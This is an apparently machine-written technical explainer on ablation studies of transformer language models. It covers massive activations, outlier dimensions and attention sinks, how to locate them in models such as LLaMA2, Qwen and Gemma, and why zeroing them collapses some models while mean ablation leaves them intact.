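# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks in ablation studies of language models

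## Ablation, the residual stream and three kinds of outlier

In an ablation study, a researcher removes or overwrites one part of a neural network while it runs and compares the output with that of the intact network. If a language model then fails at some task, the researcher concludes that the model needs that part for the task. This conclusion is informative only if the model does not need the part for everything else as well. Many language models fail at every task without a handful of numbers, so failure at any one task after removing them is no evidence about that task in particular.

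The best-known example comes from LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. While it processes a long text, it holds millions of intermediate numbers at each layer. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four of these numbers to zero, once, after the second layer, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Guessing would give around 40%, since three of the tests offer two answers and the other two mostly offer four. When the researchers instead zeroed four values of ordinary size, performance did not drop at all.

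### What an ablation measures

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of an ablation as a difference between two losses:

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $A$ is the component under study, $M^{\setminus A}$ is the same model with $A$ ablated, and $P$ is a measure of performance such as the average loss on a set of inputs. The component can be almost anything: a single number, a direction, an attention head, a whole layer. Since a network cannot run with a hole in it, "removing" a component always means putting some other value in its place, and the common methods differ in that value. If $A(x)$ is what the component would have produced on input $x$, then

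- zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0;
- mean ablation replaces it with the average of $A$ over a reference set of inputs;
- resample ablation replaces it with $A(x')$, the value that the same component takes on another input $x'$, drawn at random.

None of the three replacements depends on $x$, so each removes all the information the component carried about the current input. Li and Janson call this effect deletion, and it is the one researchers usually want to measure. They also describe spoofing, in which the replacement itself acts as a signal to the later layers. It can make the model treat $x$ as if it were some other input, or it can combine with the untouched parts of the computation to produce a state that never occurred in training. $\Delta$ includes both effects without separating them. Zero is not a neutral replacement for an activation that stays near 2,500 on every input, because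 it is so far from the activation's usual value.

A large $\Delta$ also needs something to stand against. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, which are small sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The usual tests of a circuit are necessity (the behaviour suffers without it) and sufficiency (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). But taking any set of components out of a model costs it some capacity, so Li and Subramani ablate a control set too, drawn at random from the rest of the model and matched to the circuit in number and in type of component. Their measure is

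$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

A positive value means that the circuit matters more than a random set of the same make-up. The four ordinary activations in the LLaMA2-7B experiment are a matched control of this kind. They match the four massive activations in number and layer, but not in magnitude. No control could match them in magnitude, because the largest activation that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for that model is 2,622 and the fifth-largest is only 156.9. The comparison therefore establishes that the four massive activations are needed, but not what they are needed for.

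Most of the experiments in this field report damage as perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. The intact LLaMA2-7B scores 5.47 on the WikiText corpus, which makes it about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary would score 32,000. LLaMA2-7B scored infinity when its four values were zeroed, presumably because it gave some of the correct tokens probabilities so close to zero that the arithmetic overflowed. Some papers report the loss without the exponential. Each extra unit of loss multiplies the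 perplexity by about 2.7.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token of their input as a vector of $d$ numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, $d$ is 4,096. A text of $T$ tokens becomes a table with $T$ rows and $d$ columns, called the hidden state. Each column is a coordinate, which papers also call a feature, dimension or channel. Here, an activation is one cell of the table.

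Each layer changes the table in two steps, with an attention block and then a feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for block $i$ in models of the Llama family as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\text{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

The block computes $F_i$ from a normalised copy of the hidden state and adds the result to the original. The hidden state is therefore the initial token vectors plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Li and Subramani describe it as a communication channel that all components share, since what one component adds can reach any later component directly. Blocks only add to the stream, so if an early block adds 2,000 to some coordinate of some token, that 2,000 stays there until a later block adds something close to −2,000.

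The formula above is the pre-norm design, which GPT-2 introduced and most large language models have kept. Older models such as BERT use post-norm, where the normalisation comes after the addition:

$$H_{i+1} = \text{LayerNorm}(H_i + F_i(H_i))$$

A post-norm model rescales every sum before the next block adds to it, which limits how far a value can build up. A pre-norm model does not rescale the sum, so a single coordinate can grow to thousands while its neighbours stay below one.

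RMSNorm divides a token's vector $h$ by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)} \odot g, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Normalisation divides all the coordinates of a token by the same number, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. Take a token in LLaMA2-7B with two values of magnitude 2,622 and 1,547 (the two largest that Sun, Chen and colleagues list) and suppose that the other 4,094 are around 0.2, the median. The root-mean-square size is about 48. Leaving the gain aside, the two large values become about 55 and 33 after normalisation, and the ordinary ones become 0.004. In a token without large values, the ordinary coordinates would come out near 1. For practical purposes, the next block receives a vector with only two nonzero entries. LayerNorm, the older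 operation, works in much the same way, but it first subtracts the mean of the vector, and after dividing, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$.

Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads, 32 in LLaMA2-7B. A head turns every token's normalised vector into a query, a key and a value by multiplying it with three learned matrices. It then scores each earlier token, and the current one, by the product of the current token's query with that token's key, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

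$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}, \qquad s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight. For example, a token that scores six points above a hundred others gets 80% of the total weight. Softmax also makes the weights for each token sum to one, so a head cannot give zero attention to everything, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

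The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In Llama-style models it computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)\right)$$

where $h$ is the normalised vector, SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and presses large negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product of two terms that both grow with the input lets this block produce very large outputs from moderate inputs. In LLaMA2-7B the feed-forward block of the second layer does exactly that for a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a block with this role a step-up block.

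### Massive activations

The four numbers in the opening example are massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who named them, count a value in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. Each massive activation is a single cell of the table, at a particular token and coordinate. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in coordinates 2100 and 4743, only at the first token.

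"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" describes its criterion as loose, and how much that matters depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B the values drop from 781 to 51 between the second and the third largest, so nearly any cut-off would give the same count. In LLaMA2-7B the fifth-largest value, 156.9, is above the threshold of 100 and nearly 800 times the median, so whether it qualifies depends on how one reads "around" 1,000 times. The paper counts only the first four. The phenomenon itself is not in doubt, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found it in the newer Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

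### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a whole column of the table, and the literature has two definitions that do not pick out the same columns.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) defined outlier dimensions in *LLM.int8()* while trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers, which offer 255 evenly spaced levels between the largest negative and the largest positive value. If the largest value in a vector is 60, the levels are almost 0.5 apart and values around 0.2 round to zero. Dettmers and colleagues found that the large values kept appearing in the same few coordinates. They count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it has a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about 150,000 values per sequence of 2,048 tokens met the magnitude threshold, all of them in six coordinates.

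Dettmers and colleagues chose the 6.0 threshold because keeping every coordinate with values of 6 or more at higher precision stopped the loss of quality from 8-bit arithmetic. They set the other two thresholds so that the criterion would find exactly one outlier dimension in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. They were concerned with the inputs to the matrix multiplications, most of which have already been normalised in a pre-norm model, whereas a massive activation is a value in the residual stream itself. A 6 in those inputs and a 100 in the residual stream are therefore not on the same scale.

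*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) defines outlier dimensions by the model's weights, so you can find them without running the model on any text. In BERT and its relatives, every layer ends with a LayerNorm, which has a scaling factor $\gamma$ and a bias $\beta$ for each coordinate. A coordinate is an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both lie at least three standard deviations from their means over all coordinates. BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768, 308 and 381. Their positions differ between published copies of BERT-base, so they depend on the training run, and a list made for one copy can't be used for another.

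The three-sigma rule was loosened for some models. For BERT-large, a coordinate had to meet it in only a third of the layers instead of half, and for RoBERTa the threshold was lowered to two standard deviations. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so its layers do not end with a normalisation, and the important coordinates were found by disabling the output weights one coordinate at a time and measuring the loss. The rule also cannot be applied unchanged to Llama-style models, because RMSNorm has a gain but no bias, so anyone who applies it there has to decide how to handle the bias condition.

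### Attention sinks

The remaining kind of outlier is a pattern in the attention weights. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that beyond the first two layers of LLaMA2-7B, most heads give most of their attention to the first tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. They attribute the pattern to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them.

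For a count one needs a threshold. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that a head gives to the first token over all $T$ positions of a text,

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}$$

and say that the head has a sink if $\alpha_1$ is above 0.3. The sink rate of a model is the share of its heads, over all layers, that pass. With $T = 64$, the length they use, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.07, so 0.3 is roughly four times the even share. They concede that no principle singles out this number. The result is lopsided enough that it hardly matters: 92% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B have a sink at the first token, and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B.

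*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of over 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but carries little information, such as a beginning-of-sequence marker or a comma. The second condition is sensible because a head can also attend strongly to a token whose information it needs, such as a name. The usual metrics measure only attention, so researchers must judge for themselves how much information a token carries. That judgement is fairly secure for the first token, since 90% of LLaMA2-7B's heads still had a sink there when Gu and colleagues fed the model random tokens instead of sentences.

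The survey also gives a formula that defines a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens is more than $\tau$ times the average, and cites $\tau = 1{,}000$ from earlier work. The attention weights from each of the $L$ tokens in a text sum to one, so the average token receives a total of exactly 1 and no token can receive more than $L$. Taken literally, this threshold means that a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink.

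| Outlier | What it is | Where one measures it | Published criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | One value: one token, one coordinate | Residual stream | Above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more |
| Outlier dimension, by activations | One coordinate, across many tokens | Inputs to the blocks' matrix multiplications | At least 6.0 in 25% of layers and at 6% of positions |
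| Outlier dimension, by weights | One coordinate, for all tokens | LayerNorm scale and bias | Both three standard deviations from the mean in half of the layers |
| Attention sink | One token, for many heads | Attention weights | Average attention to the first token above 0.3 |

### How far they coincide

Papers on compression sometimes refer to "outliers" without saying which kind they mean. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and 13B do not occur in outlier dimensions. They identified outlier dimensions with the activation-based criterion, counting only coordinates that met it on more than 90 of 100 sequences. This gave 10 outlier dimensions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger.

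Part of this follows from the definitions. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, coordinate 1415 of LLaMA2-7B is massive at two tokens at most, or about 0.05% of positions, while the criterion requires 6%. To qualify, it would also have to be fairly large at hundreds of ordinary tokens, and the check shows that it isn't. A search for outlier dimensions with the 6.0 rule will therefore miss the four activations whose ablation disables LLaMA2-7B.

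This result covers only two models and one of the two definitions, though, and the weight-based definition gives a different result. Sun, Chen and colleagues note that earlier work had found an outlying normalisation weight in LLaMA2-13B whose removal is catastrophic, and that it belongs to coordinate 2100, which also holds one of the model's two massive activations. So a coordinate can be an outlier by its weights and hold a massive activation at one token, yet have unremarkable activations at nearly all the others.

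Massive activations and attention sinks are much more closely linked. In ordinary text they usually fall on the same tokens, and in LLaMA2-7B attention begins to concentrate on those tokens in the layer right after the massive activations appear. But each can occur without the other. When the input is a single token repeated 64 times, every position in a LLaMA model carries massive activations, and Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate at the first token falls to zero, because no position stands out from the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found sinks without massive activations when they trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch and varied the normalisation. In the standard pre-norm version, the largest activation reached 3,818 and 46% of the heads had a sink. Another version also normalised each block's output, and normalised only the queries and keys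 on the way into attention. Its largest activation was 92, too small to count as massive, but 42% of its heads still had a sink.

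## Locating the outliers in a given model

The coordinates and tokens that hold outliers differ from model to model, so anyone who plans an ablation has to find them first. This requires only an open-weight model and ordinary text. The first three steps below follow Sun, Chen and colleagues, and the last two are checks that later work showed were necessary.

1. Run the model on about 100 long texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues took 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text.
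2. After every layer, record the three largest magnitudes in the residual stream and the median magnitude, and average each of them over the texts.
3. Pick a layer in the middle of the network and write down the coordinate, position, token and sign of each outlier. Then go back through the earlier layers to find where it first appears.
4. Repeat the run with the opposite BOS setting, adding the token if the first run lacked it and removing it otherwise.
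5. Measure the share of heads that give much of their attention to the token you suspect of being the sink.

Fewer texts would be enough to find the coordinates alone. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports the same top three coordinates on ten unrelated passages. Finding the tokens takes more varied texts. LLaMA2-7B has four massive activations in a text with a full stop or line break but only two in a text without either, and LLaMA2-70B has them on numerals such as "2" only in some contexts, such as dates. Mean ablation also requires a usable mean and spread for each outlier, which a hundred texts provide. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141 and 83.

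The run should use 32-bit numbers where memory allows. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had to use them for Google's Gemma 3 models, whose largest activations exceed the maximum of the 16-bit float16 format (about 65,500).

### Where in the network to look

In many models, the magnitudes from step 2 jump within one or two blocks near the input, stay almost level through the middle of the network and drop back near the output. In LLaMA2-7B, they stay almost level from layer 2 to layer 30.

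Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced both ends of this plateau to particular blocks by comparing what each block adds to the residual stream with what the stream already contains. The plateau starts at the step-up blocks and ends at step-down blocks, which cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign to the same coordinates. The blocks in between typically add values two or three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations.

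Block numbers count attention and feed-forward (FF) blocks in one sequence, so odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks. Block 4, for example, is the feed-forward block of layer 2. The step-up entry for Llama 3 8B is based on *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), which traced that model's massive activations to the feed-forward block of layer 2.

| Model | Layers | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
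|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4 (FF 2) | 62 (FF 31) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 8 (FF 4) | 78 (FF 39), 79 (attention 40) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4 (FF 2) | 64 (FF 32) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 8 (FF 4), 10 (FF 5) | 54 (FF 27), 55 (attention 28) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 10 (FF 5) | 90, 92, 94 (FF 45, 46, 47), 95 (attention 48) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 14 (FF 7) | 70, 72 (FF 35, 36) |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 14 (FF 7) | 79 (attention 40) |

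These layer numbers start from 1. Most software counts from 0, so layer 2 in the table is index 1 in code.

The table also shows why step 3 uses a middle layer. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the last block cancels the massive activations, so someone who inspected only the final layer's output could conclude that these models have none.

Massive activations emerge in a single layer in some models, but not in all. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern across model families. In its main example, Qwen3-4B, the layer is 7, as in the two larger Qwen3 models above. But Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks in different layers, and Owen and colleagues found that the largest values in Falcon-2-11B grow in several steps through the middle of the network. In the Gemma 2 models, Oh and colleagues saw them climb continuously and then decline, without a plateau.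 In such models the "first layer" depends on the cut-off, and zeroing the values there does not stop later blocks from writing more. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, so finding none doesn't necessarily mean the search went wrong.

### Known locations

The coordinates and tokens for the first three models below come from Sun, Chen and colleagues, who ran the models without a BOS token. The coordinates for Llama 3 8B come from Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Its tokens and the first layer for Mixtral come from Oh and colleagues.

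| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break | 2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; weak words such as "and" and "of" | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | First token | 2 |

A list like this is useful for testing search code. Code that does not recover dimensions 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B is wrong.

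Comparing the large activations with one another provides a further check for models that are not on any list. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that the affected coordinates become large together and keep almost the same ratio to one another on every affected token. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B fit this pattern. The two largest, 2,622 and 1,547, have a ratio of 1.69, and the next two, 802 and 477.3, have a ratio of 1.68 (presumably each pair belongs to one token). If one coordinate is large without the others that usually accompany it, it is worth rechecking before it is ablated.

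### The BOS token

Sun, Chen and colleagues left the BOS token out of their main experiments. Owen and colleagues object that inputs typically include it in training and in normal use, so results without it may not describe the model as people use it. They therefore test every model with and without the token.

The setting matters more in some model families than in others. Oh and colleagues placed the BOS token at different points in a short text and recorded which tokens had massive activations.

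| Model | No BOS token | BOS token first | BOS token after the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | First word, first full stop | BOS, first full stop | First word, first full stop |
| Llama 2 13B, Phi-3 | First word | BOS | First word |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | First word | BOS | First word, BOS |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | First full stop | BOS | First full stop, BOS |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | None | BOS | BOS |
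| Gemma 2 27B | None | BOS | None |

A BOS token in the first position has massive activations in all of these models, so this is the easiest setting to reproduce. Without the BOS token, a search in Gemma 2 finds no massive activations.

The table's Mistral row is disputed. Sun, Chen and colleagues list the first token among the places where Mistral-7B has massive activations without BOS. Oh and colleagues found them only at the first full stop and note the contradiction, yet an appendix to their paper, *House of Cards*, names the initial word as one of Mistral-7B's sink tokens. Both groups agree that adding BOS moves massive activations in Mixtral, so in this family it is safest to measure with exactly the inputs that the ablation will use. If Oh and colleagues are right, a script that ablates position zero in Mistral-7B removes the massive activations only when the tokenizer adds BOS.

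Some models, such as Qwen3-4B, have no BOS token to add. Shi and colleagues found Qwen3-4B's massive activations on the first token of every input they tried. In Llama and Qwen models, almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at position zero in seven of these models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there. In LLaMA2-7B, the exceptions were 113 of 32,000 tokens. Across the models, most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text.

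### The sink rate

Step 5 checks whether attention concentrates on the same token. The sink rate does this for the first token, but Gu and colleagues define it for any position $k$. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the average then runs only over the tokens that can see position $k$:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}$$

The sink rate at position $k$ is again the share of all heads, over all layers, for which this average exceeds 0.3. The first token is $k = 1$. The rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so Gu and colleagues fix $T$ at 64. The long texts from step 1 therefore have to be cut into 64-token pieces, which the model must process separately.

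If the sink is a full stop, its position $k$ changes from text to text, and a sink rate computed only at the first token can miss it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues avoid this by taking the highest score in the first half of the text, but they divide each sum by $T$ instead of $T-k+1$, which lowers the scores of later positions. For example, a full stop at position 20 of 64 might receive 40% of the attention of every token from there on. It would score 0.40 and count as a sink by Gu and colleagues' formula, but its score of $0.4 \times 45/64 = 0.28$ by the other formula would be too low to count. The two formulas agree at the first token, so rates from the two papers are comparable only for models whose sink is there.

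A high sink rate also does not prove that massive activations cause the sink. If sinks began only in the layer after the massive activations, as Shi and colleagues report, they would begin at layer 3 in Llama 3 8B. Layers 3 to 32 contain 960 of the model's 1,024 heads, or 93.75%, but its sink rate at the first token is 99.02%, or about 1,014 heads. At least 54 of the 64 heads in the first two layers must therefore pass the threshold before any massive activation exists. Sink rates for each layer would show these early sinks, which a single figure for the whole model obscures.

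### Fixed thresholds and other measures of size

The criterion for massive activations (above 100 and around 1,000 times the median) works for models with billions of parameters. Small models often show the same pattern, but at values too low to meet the criterion. McClendon and colleagues, whose main model has 51 million parameters, therefore use no threshold. They find the token with the largest activations, go to the layer where the largest value is furthest above the median, and take the largest coordinate there.

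This method always returns a coordinate, even if the model has no real outlier. To check for one, McClendon and colleagues sort the magnitudes at the sink token and compute the ratio between each pair of neighbours. They call the largest ratio the isolation. A value near 1 means that the magnitudes decline smoothly and the "outlier" is only the largest of them. In Pythia-410m, which was released with many intermediate training checkpoints, isolation grew from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. In LLaMA2-13B, the drop from 781 to 51 gives an isolation of at least 15.

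The 51-million-parameter model stays in the low range throughout. Zeroing its largest coordinate changes the token's root-mean-square size by only about 5%, whereas removing just the larger of the two massive activations at the first token in LLaMA2-7B would cut that size by about half. Ablating "the largest coordinate" is therefore a much milder intervention in the small model, and a weak effect there is little evidence that the effect would be weak in large models.

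Researchers who track outliers during training also have to choose between the largest-to-median ratio and the token's root-mean-square size, which can move in opposite directions. For example, if every coordinate shrinks, with the largest falling from 100 to 80 and the median from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio doubles from 200 to 400 while the root-mean-square size falls. McClendon and colleagues saw this kind of divergence in layer 5 of their small model, where the ratio kept rising to about 400 while the largest magnitude peaked near step 20,000 of 40,000 and then declined. Nearly all the sizeable coordinates in that layer also rose and then fell, and McClendon and colleagues attribute this decline to weight decay.

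For ablation work, the root-mean-square size is usually more informative than the ratio to the median, because it is the number RMSNorm divides by. The ratio is better for judging whether a value stands out at all. It needs a stated denominator, because Sun, Chen and colleagues take the median over all tokens and coordinates of a layer, while McClendon and colleagues take it over the coordinates of the sink token alone.

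### Why indices do not transfer

Outlier coordinates need to be located separately in each model, because they can differ even between models with the same architecture and training data. McClendon and colleagues compared three such copies of Pythia-410m, trained with different random seeds. The top three coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the standard copy, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. No coordinate occurs twice, which is what one would expect if the coordinates were random, since the model has 1,024 of them and three sets of three drawn at random would have no overlap about 97% of the time. Two copies of the 51-million-parameter model shared one coordinate, 399, but it ranked second in one and third in the other.

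Besides the coordinates themselves, the number of coordinates (one to three), the layer where they first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied across seeds. A script that assumes the sink is at position zero can therefore fail on a retrained copy of a model it worked on.

Within a single training run, the locations settle early. In the standard Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training held the top three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Checkpoints after that point can share one list of coordinates, but earlier ones can't. In the small model, the index of the largest coordinate changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207 before it settled at about step 5,000.

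A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's outlier locations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at largely the same places, and with similar values, in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have them at coordinate 2070, so they infer that Mixtral may have started from Mistral's weights. The tokens carry over less reliably than the coordinates. For example, the base Mixtral has massive activations on line breaks, but the instruction-tuned version does not.

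## Zeroing outlier coordinates or replacing them with their mean

Ablating a model's outliers takes a few lines of code once their locations are known, but the result depends on the replacement value. Setting the outlier activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero ruins the model, while setting them to their mean leaves it working as well as before.

### Zero and mean in LLaMA2

Sun, Chen and colleagues also ran the zero ablation from the opening example on LLaMA2-13B, making the edit after layer 4. They then repeated the edit in both models, setting the activations to their means over 100 RedPajama sequences instead of to zero. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, the web corpus C4 and the book corpus PG-19, and average accuracy on the five question-answering tests.

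| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

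The larger model has only two massive activations per text, and removing them lowers its accuracy by 34 points. Its perplexity on WikiText rises to 5,729, which corresponds to a loss of 8.7 per token, up from 1.6. That is only a little better than the loss of 10.4 it would get by assigning equal probability to all tokens.

The mean is a good replacement because massive activations barely change from text to text. The standard deviations of the two largest are about 5.5% of their means in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. By contrast, an activation of median size in the 7B model has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean of 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that a network adds regardless of the input.

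Both replacements remove any information these activations carry about the current text, so if the model needed that information, the mean would hurt it too. The harm from zeroing must therefore come from removing a constant that later layers depend on. In Llama 3 8B, for example, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention sinks no longer form once an early feed-forward block stops writing to the BOS token. Someone who had run only the zero ablation could easily have concluded that four activations in LLaMA2-7B hold vital information about the text.

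The mean run is also a better control than zeroing four ordinary values, because it edits the same four cells as the zero run and changes only the number written there. Ordinary values could not match the massive activations in magnitude.

In LLaMA2-7B, two of the four massive activations are at the first full stop or line break, whose position differs from text to text. Replacing each activation with its mean removes the small variations in its value but still marks where that token is. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need those variations, but not that it could do without the marking. This limitation doesn't apply to LLaMA2-13B, whose two massive activations are always at the first token.

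### How far the collapse generalises

Because LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B are closely related, Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models, including LLaMA2-7B. They report that the original code took the positions of the massive activations from one short example sentence. They instead searched for the positions in the texts themselves, and they computed separate means for the first token and for later tokens because the values differ greatly in scale between the two.

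The table gives their WikiText perplexities with a BOS token. The last column is the loss per token that zeroing adds, calculated as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.8 |
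| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,549.53 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249.02 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.01 |
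| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 0.00 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | No massive activations | |

The models fall into three widely separated groups. Six collapse, while Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Falcon-7B become poor language models but remain far better than random ones. The other eight models with massive activations degrade very little on WikiText, though some degrade more on other text. For example, Falcon-2-11B's perplexity on PG-19 rises by 20%, from 9.87 to 11.86.

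Replacing massive activations with their mean, on the other hand, leaves WikiText perplexity unchanged to two decimals in 16 of the 17 models that have them, and almost unchanged in Gemma-3-4B. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still summarises the research in general terms, stating that zeroing massive activations degrades performance significantly and that setting them to their mean changes almost nothing. The statement about the mean holds for every model in the table, but zeroing does serious harm in only nine of the 17.

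Owen and colleagues call massive activations "detrimental" if *removing* them hurts the model, which is an unexpected use of the word.

The exact size of a collapse means little. Zeroing gives LLaMA2-7B a perplexity of 8,977 in this table and an infinite one in the original experiment, but the model is useless in both cases. It does matter whether the perplexity exceeds the vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand tokens for these models. A model that had only lost its information about the text could still assign equal probability to every token, which would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B have far higher perplexities, so they must be assigning high probability to wrong tokens. This suggests that the zeros act partly as a false signal, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

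### Which models collapse

Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of how much harm zeroing does, but they noticed a weak pattern in how the largest activation changes from layer to layer. Zeroing tends to do more harm if this value jumps in the first few layers, stays almost constant through the middle and drops quickly at the end, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Falcon-7B the rise and fall are slightly more gradual, and the harm is moderate. In Falcon-2-11B the value climbs in several steps through the middle layers, and there is little harm. Gemma-7B doesn't fit the pattern, since its largest activation spikes in the last layer instead of falling, yet zeroing causes the worst collapse of all there.

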